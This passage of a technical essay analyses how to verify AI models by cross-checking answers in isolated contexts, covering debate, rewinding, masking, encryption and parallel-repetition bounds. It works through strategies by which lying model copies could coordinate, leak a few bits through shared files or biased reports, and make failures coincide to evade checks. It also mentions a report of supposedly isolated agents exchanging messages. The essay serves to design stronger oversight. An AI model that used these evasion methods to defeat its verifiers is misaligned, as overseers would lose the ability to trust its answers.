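*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of asking survey questions: all in one prompt, one after another in the same conversation, and each in a fresh context. Ten models answered as 7,530 real survey respondents, rating their warmth towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The layout made little practical difference to the error in individual answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average error was about 18 points with all three. However, the spread of answers within groups of respondents matched the real spread about 8% better with one prompt than with fresh contexts. As with the flips, most of this change was not visible in individual accuracy.

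If an early answer is wrong, the model may make further false claims to support it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions written for the study. The models often answered incorrectly and then justified the answer with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. A verifier who asks a follow-up question in the same conversation may therefore get an answer that agrees with the earlier mistake, while asking it in a fresh context would often expose the mistake.

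Newer experiments show that earlier errors can cause later ones even in simple tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up numbers and keeping a running total over many steps. Models made more mistakes when their own past mistakes were in the context. They did better when they could see only the most recent turns, which were enough because each step needed only the latest total. Prompting them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect didn't depend on model size and disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering.

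A cross-check can catch later errors that contradict earlier ones, but not errors that repeat them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared earlier in the conversation. More than 75% of the wrong options the models chose repeated one of those earlier mistakes. A model choosing at random among three wrong options would repeat a single earlier mistake a third of the time, or more often if several different mistakes had appeared.

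The models also became more confident after seeing the planted answers, so a verifier could not rely on low confidence as a warning. The experimenters picked the planted mistakes at random rather than using the models' own errors. The random choice makes it clear that the context influenced the answers, but how often this happens could differ for a model's own mistakes.

The effects in these studies are not strategic coordination. A model that rates one comment differently because of another gains nothing by it, since no test compares the two ratings. A model that repeats an earlier mistake may pass a cross-check without planning to. None of these studies tests whether a model would deliberately make its answers consistent across a batch of cross-checks to protect a false claim. Such a test would need related questions, a reason for the model to hide the falsehood, and a comparison between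 shared and separate contexts. The flip rates are not a substitute, because they measure only how ordinary answers vary.

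## Ways to keep answers from seeing one another

To keep a model's answers independent, the verifier has to control what the model can read. Telling the model to judge each item on its own is not enough, because the other items are still in its context and a lying prover can use them. The verifier can give each question to a fresh copy of the model, restore one copy to an earlier state before each question, or mask the other questions inside a single prompt. It can also encrypt the questions, but this gives a weaker guarantee.

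### Fresh copies and cross-examination

The most direct method is to ask each question in a new context, although each copy of the model then has to read the background again.

Fresh copies are also useful in debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker verifier picks the winner. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let the verifier and both debaters question copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate with one another. They call this cross-examination and credit it to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, whose earlier work extended the range of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Adding a second prover to an interactive proof extends its range in the same way.

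A copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate is useful against ambiguous claims. Suppose a debater argues that every night shift is "covered" and that covered shifts need no agency staff. It defends the first claim by counting a senior nurse on call at home as cover, but defends the second by saying that cover means a senior nurse on the ward. The opponent can ask fresh copies, which have seen only the opening statement, what "covered" means. If the copies agree, the opponent knows which claim to attack, and if they disagree, it can show the verifier the contradiction.

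Cross-examination can also make the verifier's work very small. Suppose a computation takes T steps, some of which query an oracle, such as a human judge, with a question of length l. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has three steps.

1. The first debater writes out the result of every step.
2. The second debater names a step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier results that this step uses.
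3. The verifier reads only those results and redoes the one step, asking the oracle if necessary.

The verifier needs O(l log T) time and asks the oracle a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. The log T factor comes only from the address of an entry getting longer as the record grows. Without cross-examination, the protocol repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation, and the verifier reads the computer's entire memory at each stage. That takes O(S log T) time, where S is the amount of memory and may be far larger than one question.

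The first debater does not have to send the whole record if fresh copies can supply single entries from it. Each entry must come from a copy that has seen neither the objection nor the requests for other entries. Otherwise the debater could adjust the entries to make the disputed step look right.

The theorem assumes that one debater is honest. If the first debater lies, an honest opponent will point to a wrong step. But if both debaters are copies of one dishonest model, the second can point to a correct step, and the verifier will accept the false claim. Two-prover games don't need this assumption because the verifier picks the questions itself.

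Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use the word cross-examination differently. Their cross-examiner is the opposing debater, which either accepts each claim or stops the debate and has the verifier check it. Their protocol, which they take from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses independent copies of the debaters only to supply random numbers. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol keeps the fractional part of the sum. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is random and the other does not depend on it. Using copies stops a dishonest debater from choosing its number after seeing its opponent's.

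### Rewinding a single model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that getting a fresh copy takes fewer resources if you question the same model again after removing the earlier messages from its context. Guan and colleagues build a general theory on this idea. In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier can return the prover to any earlier point and ask a different question from there.

Formally, a prover is a function P from lists of messages to replies, and the verifier may ask for the value of P on any list. To get P(m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub>) and P(m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>3</sub>), the verifier sends m<sub>1</sub> and then m<sub>2</sub>, restores the prover to its state after m<sub>1</sub>, and sends m<sub>3</sub>. The proof has soundness error at most δ if no function P makes the verifier accept a false claim with probability above δ.

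The reply to m<sub>3</sub> cannot depend on m<sub>2</sub>, because the verifier overwrote the state that held everything the prover computed from m<sub>2</sub>. So once m<sub>1</sub> is fixed, the prover has one fixed reply to each possible next question.

A rewindable model can play both provers in the roster test.

1. The verifier saves the model's state before asking anything.
2. It tells the model that it is the rule copy, sends the rule, and records the three entries.
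3. It restores the saved state, tells the model that it is the shift copy, sends the single shift, and records the entry.
4. It compares the answers as before.

To see that the 0.9 bound still holds, take any cheating function P. Its replies to messages labelled "rule copy" are a strategy for one prover, and its replies to messages labelled "shift copy" are a strategy for the other. Each reply depends only on its own question, so two provers in separate rooms could use the same strategies and would pass equally often. Guan and colleagues prove the general version: any multi-prover proof becomes a rewindable one with the same soundness error and the same running time for the prover. (Converting a rewindable proof into a two-prover one raises the soundness error.)

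The same argument covers repeated tests, as long as the verifier restores the initial state before every question.

The saved state has to include the model's random number generator. If a restore doesn't reset the generator, and a long answer uses more random numbers than a short one, the length of one answer changes where in the sequence the next one starts. The next answer can then depend on the length of an answer that the verifier meant to erase.

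Rewinding also stops a prover that never sends its long proof from adapting each requested symbol to the earlier requests. For each symbol it wants to read, the verifier restores the prover to the moment it finished the proof and asks for only that symbol. The soundness error is then no larger than if the prover had sent the whole proof first.

Guan and colleagues use this to check ε-robust computations without the cryptographic fingerprint from the protocol for contract review. In each run, the verifier checks (ln 6)/ε randomly chosen oracle answers against the oracle itself, and accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3. If a contract's verdict stays the same even when 5% of the judgements are wrong, one run takes 36 human judgements. Five runs, with a restore before each, take 180 judgements and lower that bound to 3<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.4%.

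The verifier has to process the description of the computation once. After that, its time for each new input depends mainly on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output. Unlike in the earlier protocols without cryptography, it depends very little on the size of the computation. The prover's time grows in proportion to the computation's size.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the overhead on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle is a small classifier that guesses the digit in an image from only six pixels. It classifies about 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly. The computation queries the oracle on many views of one image and outputs whether more than half support a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2<sup>8</sup> (256) to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million), with a soundness error of at most 2<sup>−40</sup>, or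 about one in a trillion.

| Oracle questions in the full computation | Verifier's oracle questions (median) | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct computation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 |

The median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 across all sizes, because it depends only on the robustness and the target error, and the median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32. If more than 31% of the recorded answers must be wrong for the output to be false, 77 random picks miss every wrong answer with probability below 2<sup>−41</sup>.

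The verifier saved time only on large computations. It became faster than direct computation at about seven million views, while the prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation at the largest sizes. This comparison understates the protocol's benefit because the program had computed the oracle's answers in advance and only had to look them up. If a person or a large model had to produce each answer, querying the oracle would take most of the time, and the verifier would become faster than direct computation with far fewer views.

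The task was also easy because Guan and colleagues used 50 images selected for robustness and, as they acknowledge, a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is needed for computations that process the oracle's answers further or use them to choose later questions. All the runs they report used honest provers and passed, so the evidence that cheating fails comes from the proof, not the experiment.

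A second experiment replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock, an existing proof system for ordinary computations without an oracle, with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run. With Flock's usual method, it could keep trying offline until it succeeded, so the system needs a much larger safety margin.

Both experiments leave out the work of saving and restoring the prover's state. The protocol restores the prover before every query, and with a real model each restore copies the state. In a language model, most of the state is a cache of numbers computed for each token the model has read. A model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs about 0.33 megabytes per token. After fifty pages of background, or about 25,000 tokens, its state is about 8 gigabytes.

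### Masks and cached prefixes

The verifier can sometimes keep answers separate with a single copy of this cache. When a decoder-only model processes a token, a mask determines which earlier tokens it can use, normally all of them. The verifier can instead use a mask that limits each question and its answer to the shared background and their own tokens. Questions 11 and 12 are then in the same prompt, but no information can flow between them, so they have separate contexts for the purpose of a cross-check.

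Full separability requires more than hiding the other questions' texts:

- The mask must also hide the other answers, or the verdict channel stays open.
- The background must come before all the questions and must not contain or draw on any of them.
- Position numbers must restart after the background for every question. Otherwise, question 12 would have a different position from question 1, and the model's answer could depend on its slot.
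- Nothing else in the system may mix the questions. In some models, tokens compete for places in specialised subnetworks with limited capacity, so the tokens of one question can affect how the model processes another. Rounding can also vary with what else the processor is computing.

If all four conditions hold, the model performs the same computation for each question as it would in a fresh context with the same background. The verifier can then multiply pass probabilities as it would with separate copies.

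A cached prefix gives the same separation without a special mask. The model reads the background once, the system saves the resulting cache, and every question starts from that saved point, which is rewinding in practice. The questions can all use the same cache because none of them needs to change it, so the system doesn't have to copy its 8 gigabytes forty times.

Caching the shared background can greatly reduce the number of tokens the model processes. Suppose forty questions share 25,000 tokens of background, and each question with its answer takes 100 tokens. With forty fresh contexts, the model processes 40 × 25,100 = 1,004,000 tokens. With a cached prefix, it processes 25,000 + 40 × 100 = 29,000 tokens, about 35 times fewer. Putting all forty questions in one ordinary prompt also takes 29,000 tokens, but it lets the answers influence one another.

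Caching saves much less when most of the text is specific to individual questions. With 200 tokens of shared instructions and 2,000 tokens per question, forty fresh contexts process 88,000 tokens. A cached prefix reduces this to 80,200, the same as an ordinary batch. In both cases, a verifier with enough control over how the model runs can get separate answers while processing about as many tokens as a batch would. Commercial services commonly offer cached prefixes, but using a custom mask usually requires running the model oneself.

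### Encrypted questions and no-signaling

A verifier that does not control the machine cannot be sure that a new context is really new. If the model runs on another company's computers, the prover might record every question. Encryption seems to solve this problem. The verifier encrypts the rule with one key and the single shift with another, and sends both to the same prover. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer turn an encrypted question into an encrypted answer without decrypting either. An honest system would run the model on each question separately, and the verifier would decrypt the two answers and compare them.

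Running a large language model this way is far slower than running it normally, and even a fast version would not give the same guarantee as two rooms.

Encryption does prevent each answer from revealing the other question. Suppose the prover answered "yes" for shift 802 in 40% of cases when the encrypted rule was A, and in 20% when it was B. Someone with the key for the shift question but not the one for the rule could then tell an encryption of A from an encryption of B by repeatedly sending the encrypted rule to the prover with shift 802 and decrypting the answer about the shift. A secure encryption scheme makes that impossible, so the probability of each answer can depend only on its own question, apart from a negligible difference. This condition is called no-signaling.

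Two separated provers always satisfy no-signaling, but the condition also allows strategies that separated provers could never carry out. It restricts each answer taken alone and says nothing about how the two answers go together. The roster test shows how much this matters. Consider the following strategy:

1. For the rule, pick one of its three shifts at random, and report that only this shift has a senior nurse.
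2. For the single shift, report the same entry as in the answer to the rule.

The answer to the rule is equally likely to be any of the three valid patterns, whichever shift the verifier asks about. The answer about the shift is "yes" with probability 1/3, whichever rule the verifier picks. The strategy is therefore no-signaling. It still passes with probability 1, because the three entries always satisfy the rule and the two answers always match. Two separated liars pass with probability at most 0.9.

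To use this strategy on encrypted questions, a prover would have to make two hidden answers match without reading either question. The ordinary definition of secure encryption does not rule this out, and some encryption schemes allow correlations of this general kind. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues drew attention to the gap in 2004 and called such correlations spooky interactions. Because of this gap, a verifier cannot simply encrypt an ordinary two-prover test and keep its bound. In 2014, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum designed proofs that remain sound against every no-signaling strategy. These proofs cover computations whose steps are known, and they use more than two provers. The verifier can encrypt the questions for all the provers and send them to a single machine.

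### What the copies may share

The two-prover bound still holds when copies share weights, because it already allows the provers to coordinate before they receive their questions. Shared weights can lead honest copies to make the same mistakes, but they do not reveal to one copy which question the other has received. The bound fails when a copy can read anything that depends on the other copy's question.

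| What the copies share | Can it depend on the other copy's question? | Does the two-prover bound hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, instructions and background documents | No | Yes |
| A plan or list of random numbers from before the test | No | Yes |
| A notes file that both can edit during the test | Yes | No |
| A search tool that shows recent searches | Yes | No |
| Weights that the developer updates between the questions | Yes | No |

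Rewinding has the same weakness. Guan and colleagues stress that their soundness guarantee fails if the prover can use external storage that the verifier does not rewind. A model that writes "asked about shift 802" to a file can read the note after the verifier restores its earlier state, and so learn what it was asked before.

Very little communication is enough to do damage. Suppose the liars' best roster breaks 30% of the rules, and each broken rule lacks a senior nurse, so changing any one of its three entries repairs it. Without communication, when a rule is broken, the rule copy has a one-in-three chance of changing the entry the verifier checks, so the pair passes a test with probability 0.9. Now suppose the shift copy can send a single bit to indicate whether its shift number is odd or even.

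The rule copy can then change an entry whose shift number has the opposite parity, since the verifier is certain not to check that entry. Such an entry exists unless all three numbers are odd or all three are even, which happens for about a quarter of random rules. The pair therefore fails with probability 0.3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.025, and its chance of passing twenty separate tests rises from 12% to 60%. With two bits per test, enough to give the remainder when the shift number is divided by four, that chance rises to about 88%.

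A verifier needs to check that contexts designed to be separate actually are. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages.

The verifier can also accidentally let copies communicate if it shows one copy's answer to another, for example to ask for a comment. Even accurate answers can carry extra information. Holland and colleagues analysed a debater that reports a probability in each round and shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a secret yes-or-no fact. Because the opponent has to allow for sampling error when it checks each report, shifts below 1/(16d) have almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning. Here, d grows with how sensitive the computation is to errors in the oracle's answers.

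The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of rounds, until the whole secret has leaked. For d = 150, the smallest value Holland and colleagues consider, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, and Δ<sup>2</sup>T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. They suggest letting the opponent challenge the average error over the last W rounds as well as each single report. With d = 150 and W = 10,000, this catches steady shifts of 1/15,000 or more, but the verifier has to check many more reports whenever the opponent challenges an average.

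## What batching guarantees when two contexts are kept apart

When two isolated contexts each receive a batch of n questions, neither copy can see the other's list, but each can read all of its own before answering. The shift copy's answer for shift 802 can therefore depend on the rest of its list, so 0.9<sup>n</sup> is no longer a proven limit.

The CHSH game, from quantum physics, shows how liars can use this freedom. The verifier sends each prover a random bit (0 or 1), and each prover answers with a bit. The answers must differ if both questions were 1 and must match otherwise. Provers that always answer 0 fail only when both questions are 1, so they pass with probability 3/4, and no strategy does better. They would pass two independent tests with probability 9/16. But *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (Kempe and Regev, 2009) gives a higher probability,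 5/8, for the best strategy when two copies are played in parallel.

The following strategy reaches 5/8. Call the first prover's two questions x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and the second prover's y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>.

- In the first test, the first prover answers 1 only if x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are both 1, and the second prover answers 0.
- In the second test, the first prover answers 0, and the second prover answers 1 only if y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are both 1.

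If x<sub>2</sub> equals y<sub>1</sub>, which happens half the time, the provers pass both tests. If not, they still pass both when x<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are 0, which happens in a quarter of the remaining cases. Their probability of passing both is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Each prover uses its question from one test to choose its answer in the other, which it couldn't do if every test had its own pair of contexts.

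However, batching doesn't make any single test easier. Suppose a batch strategy passed the seventh roster test more than 90% of the time. Two copies facing only one test could then use shared coin flips to invent the other question pairs, put their real questions in seventh place, and pass more than 90% of the time, which contradicts the bound for a single test. Liars therefore fail at least 10% of the tests on average, and they pass a whole batch at most 90% of the time. Batching only gives them some control over how their failures are spread.

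### A bound for every two-prover game

Ran Raz proved in 1998 that this control is limited. For every two-prover game with a value below 1, the chance of passing n parallel tests falls exponentially with n. His bound has the form w<sup>n/log s</sup>, where s is the number of possible answers and w is a number below 1 that depends only on the value v of a single test. Holenstein simplified the proof and gave an explicit formula:

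v(G<sup>n</sup>) ≤ (1 − (1 − v)<sup>3</sup>/6000)<sup>n/log<sub>2</sub>(|A||B|)</sup>

Here G<sup>n</sup> is the game G repeated n times in parallel, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of answers available to the two provers in one test. In the roster test, the rule copy has three useful answers, because only three patterns of "yes" and "no" satisfy a rule. The shift copy has two. So |A||B| is 6, and its base-2 logarithm is about 2.58. With v = 0.9, the number in the large brackets is 1 − 1/6,000,000, and the bound drops below 1% only after about 71 million tests.

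The main idea of the proof is that passing some tests can't make all the others much easier. If the liars have passed a set of tests, and this was not too unlikely, then at least one remaining test is still nearly as hard as a fresh one, so they pass it with probability only slightly above v. Otherwise, two liars facing a single test could treat their questions as part of an imaginary batch in which those earlier tests had gone well, use shared coin flips to invent the rest of the batch, and answer as their batch strategy prescribes. They would then pass with probability well above v, which is impossible. Repeating the argument yields a chain of hard tests, each of which lowers the liars' chance of passing the whole batch by a constant factor.

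The bound is weak because this chain contains only a small share of the batch. *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound* (Rao, 2010) gives a version of the proof that lets us calculate the share. With v = 0.9 and a yes-or-no answer from one prover, the chain gains one link for about every 270,000 tests, and each link multiplies the liars' chance by at most 0.95. Getting that chance below 1% takes 90 links, or about 24 million tests. Holenstein's formula gives three times as many, but he did not try to minimise its constant of 6,000.

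### A stronger bound for projection games

The roster test allows a much better bound because it is a projection game, in which the first prover's answer leaves exactly one acceptable answer for the second. Once the rule copy has reported "yes, no, no" for shifts 14, 802 and 2,311, the only acceptable answer about shift 802 is "no".

Many other cross-checks can take this form. The verifier puts q related questions to one context, repeats one of them in the other context, and compares the two answers. Rao explains that if every fixed table of answers violates the required relation with probability at least γ, the game has a value of at most 1 − γ/q. The roster test has γ = 0.3 and q = 3, which gives 0.9 again.

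Dinur and Steurer (2014), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that every projection game with value at most v satisfies

v(G<sup>n</sup>) ≤ (2√v/(1 + v))<sup>n/2</sup>

This formula does not include the number of possible answers, so the bound is the same whether the first prover reports three entries per question or a page of them.

The proof uses a related test. For the roster, the verifier would pick a shift, choose two rules that contain it, and send each rule to a separate rule copy. The copies use the same strategy, and they pass if they report the same entry for the shared shift. C(G) is their best chance of passing. The bound then follows in three steps.

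1. The two tests are about equally hard: v(G)<sup>2</sup> ≤ C(G) ≤ v(G).
2. Adding a copy of G to any other projection game H multiplies C(H) by at most 2√C(G)/(1 + C(G)). No such rule holds for ordinary values, as a game by Uriel Feige demonstrates.
3. Applying step 2 repeatedly shows that C(G<sup>n</sup>) is at most (2√v/(1 + v))<sup>n</sup>. By step 1, v(G<sup>n</sup>) is at most the square root of C(G<sup>n</sup>), which halves the exponent.

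For v = 0.9, the number in brackets is about 0.9986, and the bound falls below 1% after about 6,640 tests. The table lists the number of tests needed to reach 1% for three values of v.

| Value of one test | Independent tests | Two batches, projection bound | Two batches, Holenstein's bound (3 and 2 possible answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 157 | about 571,000 |
| 0.9 | 44 | about 6,640 | about 71 million |
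| 0.99 | 459 | about 729,000 | about 71 billion |

The gap widens as v approaches 1. If liars fail a single test half as often, the verifier needs about twice as many tests if the tests are independent, four times as many under the projection bound, and eight times as many under Holenstein's. Dinur and Steurer's formula was the first to show that repetition also lowers the value of projection games that liars already rarely win. *Small value parallel repetition for general games* (Braverman and Garg, 2014) extended this to all two-prover games.

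For a batch of twenty roster tests, the projection formula gives a limit of 98.6%. This is weaker than the 90% limit from any single test, and the formula doesn't drop below 90% until the batch contains 152 tests. Dinur and Steurer's separate theorem for small batches shows that the liars' chance of failing grows at least in proportion to √n as long as n is much smaller than 1/(1 − v)<sup>2</sup>, which is 100 here. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't give a percentage. The verifier is guaranteed only that liars pass all twenty tests with probability at most 90%, compared with 12% in fully separate contexts.

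### How much the guarantees may overstate the danger

These bounds hold against the best possible cheating and do not predict how often a real model would pass. To do better than v<sup>n</sup>, the copies need a joint strategy suited to the game, which may be hard to find or may not exist. The number of roster tests needed to cut the liars' chance of passing to 1% is between 44 and about 6,640. It can't be lower than 44 because liars can always treat the tests separately, and the bounds guarantee that about 6,640 is enough.

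No theorem that covers all projection games can close this gap. In *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, Raz (2008) analysed the odd-cycle game, a projection game in which the required number of tests does grow with the square of 1/(1 − v).

Barak, Rao and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Free Projection Games*, proved a stronger bound, without the square, for tests where the verifier draws the two provers' questions independently. This bound doesn't cover the roster test, whose questions aren't independent because the single shift always comes from the rule.

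A verifier that requires a proven 1% bound may save few tokens by batching. With 25,000 tokens of background and 100 tokens per question, as in the caching example, running 44 tests in 88 fresh contexts takes about 2.2 million tokens. Two batched contexts with 6,640 questions each take about 1.4 million, if the model can handle 689,000 tokens in one context. If the verifier can cache the background, 88 separate answers take only 33,800 tokens.

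### Allowing some failed checks

An honest model that fails 1% of tests would almost never pass 6,640 in a row. The verifier therefore has to allow a limited number of failures, and setting that limit requires knowing how often a lying model could stay within it.

Rao's threshold theorem answers this question for two batched contexts. Write the value of one test as 1 − ε, and suppose the verifier accepts if the provers pass more than a fraction 1 − ε + δ of n parallel tests. Liars then succeed with probability at most

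2(1 − (δ/2)/(1 − ε + 3δ/4))<sup>r</sup>, where r = αδ<sup>2</sup>n/(c − log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ε + δ/4))

There are 2<sup>c</sup> possible answers, and α is a fixed constant. Since r is proportional to n, the liars' chance of passing still falls exponentially, but more slowly when the threshold is close to their average pass rate.

In the proof, the verifier looks at a random sample of the tests. If the liars had passed too many tests overall, they would probably have passed every test in the sample. But the chain argument shows that they are unlikely to pass every test in the sample.

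For the roster test with a threshold of 95%, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the base raised to the power r is about 0.973. Rao did not try to optimise the constants in the proof, which lead to roughly a billion tests for a 1% bound. Rao notes that the term c is unnecessary for projection games.

With fully separate contexts, 200 tests are enough to distinguish liars from an honest model. If the verifier accepts up to nine failures, liars with a 90% chance of passing each test pass the whole batch about 0.35% of the time. An honest model with a 1% chance of failing each test passes the batch more than 99.99% of the time.

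A threshold is useful only if honest provers fail less often than liars. In Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading experiments, moving an item to a new batch flipped 6–22% of decisions. If being in different batches made two honest copies disagree about 15% of the shifts, the copies would fail more often than skilful liars, who need to fail only 10% of roster tests. The verifier could not then tell honest provers from liars by counting failures, however many tests it ran.

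*Non-signalling parallel repetition using de Finetti reductions* (Arnon-Friedman, Renner and Vidick, 2014) proves a threshold theorem that covers a wider range of strategies. The theorem assumes only no-signaling, the condition that encrypted questions enforce. But the threshold must exceed the best pass rate of no-signaling provers, and those provers can pass the roster test every time, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an encrypted version of that test.

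### Conditions for using the bounds

The verifier must draw each question pair independently of the others, although the rule and the shift within a pair are related by design. A verifier breaks this condition if it takes all its rules from one ward or chooses later questions after reading earlier answers. In the extreme case, it sends the same randomly chosen pair twenty times, and liars who can pass one test with probability 0.9 can pass all twenty with the same probability.

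The contexts must also have no channel between them. If the copies can exchange k bits over the whole batch, their chance of passing rises by a factor of at most 2<sup>k</sup>. Copies without a channel could guess all k bits in advance and be right with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>, so a larger gain would contradict the original bound. Seven leaked bits are enough to cancel a 1% guarantee. Under the projection bound with v = 0.9, the verifier needs about 1,000 extra tests to compensate for each leaked bit, compared with about seven in fully separate contexts.

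This guessing argument may overestimate how much larger leaks help the provers. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026) identifies the amount of communication per test at which the exponential decay ends. This threshold equals the least information about their questions that two provers must reveal to each other to pass a single test with certainty. If they exchange fewer bits per test than this, by any fixed margin, their chance of passing the batch still falls exponentially as the batch grows. If they exchange slightly more, they can pass almost every large batch. Suruga used ChatGPT to discover the result and takes responsibility for the proof.

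Finally, the verifier needs a reliable upper bound on v. It can't get one by measuring how often a model fails, since a more skilful liar might fail less. If the best roster broke only 0.01% of the rules instead of 30%, the verifier would need about 138,000 independent tests, or about 66 billion under the projection bound.

All these bounds are for two provers, and researchers can prove less about batches when each test includes a third context. According to *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025), the only known bound that covers every game with three or more provers is 1/α(n), where α is the inverse Ackermann function. This function grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any batch anyone could assemble, so the bound stays above one in five.

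Researchers have found better bounds for some of these games. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) covers a large class that includes many three-prover games, although its bound also shrinks very slowly. Braverman and Minzer proved exponential decay for XOR games with any number of provers. In these games, each prover answers with a number, and the verifier checks only whether the sum has the right remainder when divided by a fixed prime. For other tests with three or more provers, a verifier can still multiply the pass probabilities if it gives each question its own context.

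## How failures are made to coincide, and why long answers help

Liars who answer a batch in two separate contexts can make their failures fall in the same batches, though they cannot lower their average number of failures. In the CHSH game, grouping failures this way raised their chance of passing two tests from 9/16 to 5/8. In 1991 Uriel Feige described a game in which this method makes passing two tests no harder than passing one.

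### Feige's game

Feige called the game non-interactive agreement. The verifier sends a random bit to each of two provers, Alice and Bob, and neither sees the other's bit. Each then names a prover and states a bit. They pass if they name the same prover and both state the bit that prover received. If Alice receives 0 and Bob receives 1, they pass by both answering "Alice, 0" or both answering "Bob, 1".

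They can pass half the time by always naming Alice. Alice reports her own bit, and Bob guesses 0.

No strategy does better, so the value of the game is 1/2. If either prover gives the same name whichever bit arrives, the pair can pass only when both give that name. The prover who isn't named then has to guess the named prover's random bit, which works at most half the time. Otherwise, each prover names Alice for one value of their own bit and Bob for the other. They then name different provers for two of the four possible pairs of bits, and fail on both.

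In two parallel rounds, each prover receives two bits before answering. Treating the rounds separately would give a 1/4 chance of passing both. Dinur and Steurer describe Feige's better strategy:

- Alice answers "Alice, x" in round 1 and "Bob, x" in round 2, where x is her first bit.
- Bob answers "Alice, y" in round 1 and "Bob, y" in round 2, where y is his second bit.

Alice is right about her own bit in round 1, and Bob is right about his own bit in round 2. In each round, the other player is right only if x equals y.

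| Alice's first bit | Bob's second bit | Alice's answers | Bob's answers | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Alice, 0"; "Bob, 0" | "Alice, 0"; "Bob, 0" | pass | pass |
| 0 | 1 | "Alice, 0"; "Bob, 0" | "Alice, 1"; "Bob, 1" | fail | fail |
| 1 | 0 | "Alice, 1"; "Bob, 1" | "Alice, 0"; "Bob, 0" | fail | fail |
| 1 | 1 | "Alice, 1"; "Bob, 1" | "Alice, 1"; "Bob, 1" | pass | pass |

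Alice's second bit and Bob's first bit make no difference. The provers pass both rounds exactly when the other two bits agree, which happens half the time. They cannot do better, because they can pass the first round at most half the time, so the value of the doubled game is still 1/2.

### One bet on two rounds

The only change is in which rounds the liars fail together. Each round on its own is as hard as before, and they still fail half the rounds on average.

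| Result of two rounds | Independent rounds | Feige's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 25% | 50% |
| Pass one | 50% | 0% |
| Fail both | 25% | 50% |

The liars can split a batch of twenty rounds into ten pairs and use the strategy on each pair. They then pass the batch with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand, the same as for ten independent rounds. With twenty independent rounds, they would pass about once in a million batches.

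There may be even better strategies for large batches, but their advantage is limited. Dinur and Steurer say their projection bound covers Feige's game, so getting the liars' chance of success below 1% takes at most 157 rounds. Because of the pairing strategy, it takes at least 13, whereas seven would be enough if the rounds were independent.

Dinur and Steurer's proof avoids the problem in Feige's example by using a related test, in which two copies of Bob pass if their answers fit the same reply from Alice. The best chance of passing this test is 1/2 for a single round. If both copies use Feige's strategy for two rounds, each copy's second bit has to equal Alice's first bit, so they pass with probability 1/4. Dinur and Steurer did not work out whether another strategy does better for two rounds.

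Feige's strategy works because an answer in one round can use a question from the other. In each round, one prover knows the right bit and the other has to guess it. Alice uses her bit from round 1 as her guess in round 2, and Bob uses his bit from round 2 as his guess in round 1. The guesses are both right if these two bits agree and both wrong otherwise, so the cheating provers are as likely to pass both rounds as to pass either one.

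Alice and Bob also need to be able to choose which prover to name, so that Bob guesses in round 1 and Alice guesses in round 2. If the rules required both to name Alice every time, Bob would have to guess two independent bits about which he has no information, and the pair would pass both rounds with probability 1/4.

Taking away the provers' choice of which prover to name does not always stop them from making their failures coincide. Suppose the verifier tosses a coin in each round to decide which prover they must both name, and tells them the result. Half the time, the two rounds require different names, and Feige's strategy still passes with probability 1/2. The rest of the time, the provers pass with probability 1/4, so their overall chance is 3/8.

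Holenstein describes a variation on Fortnow's counterexample that produces the same effect without any names. The verifier sends Alice and Bob the bits (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability 1/3, and each prover answers with one bit. They pass if exactly one of them has a 1 as their question or answer. The value of this game is 2/3.

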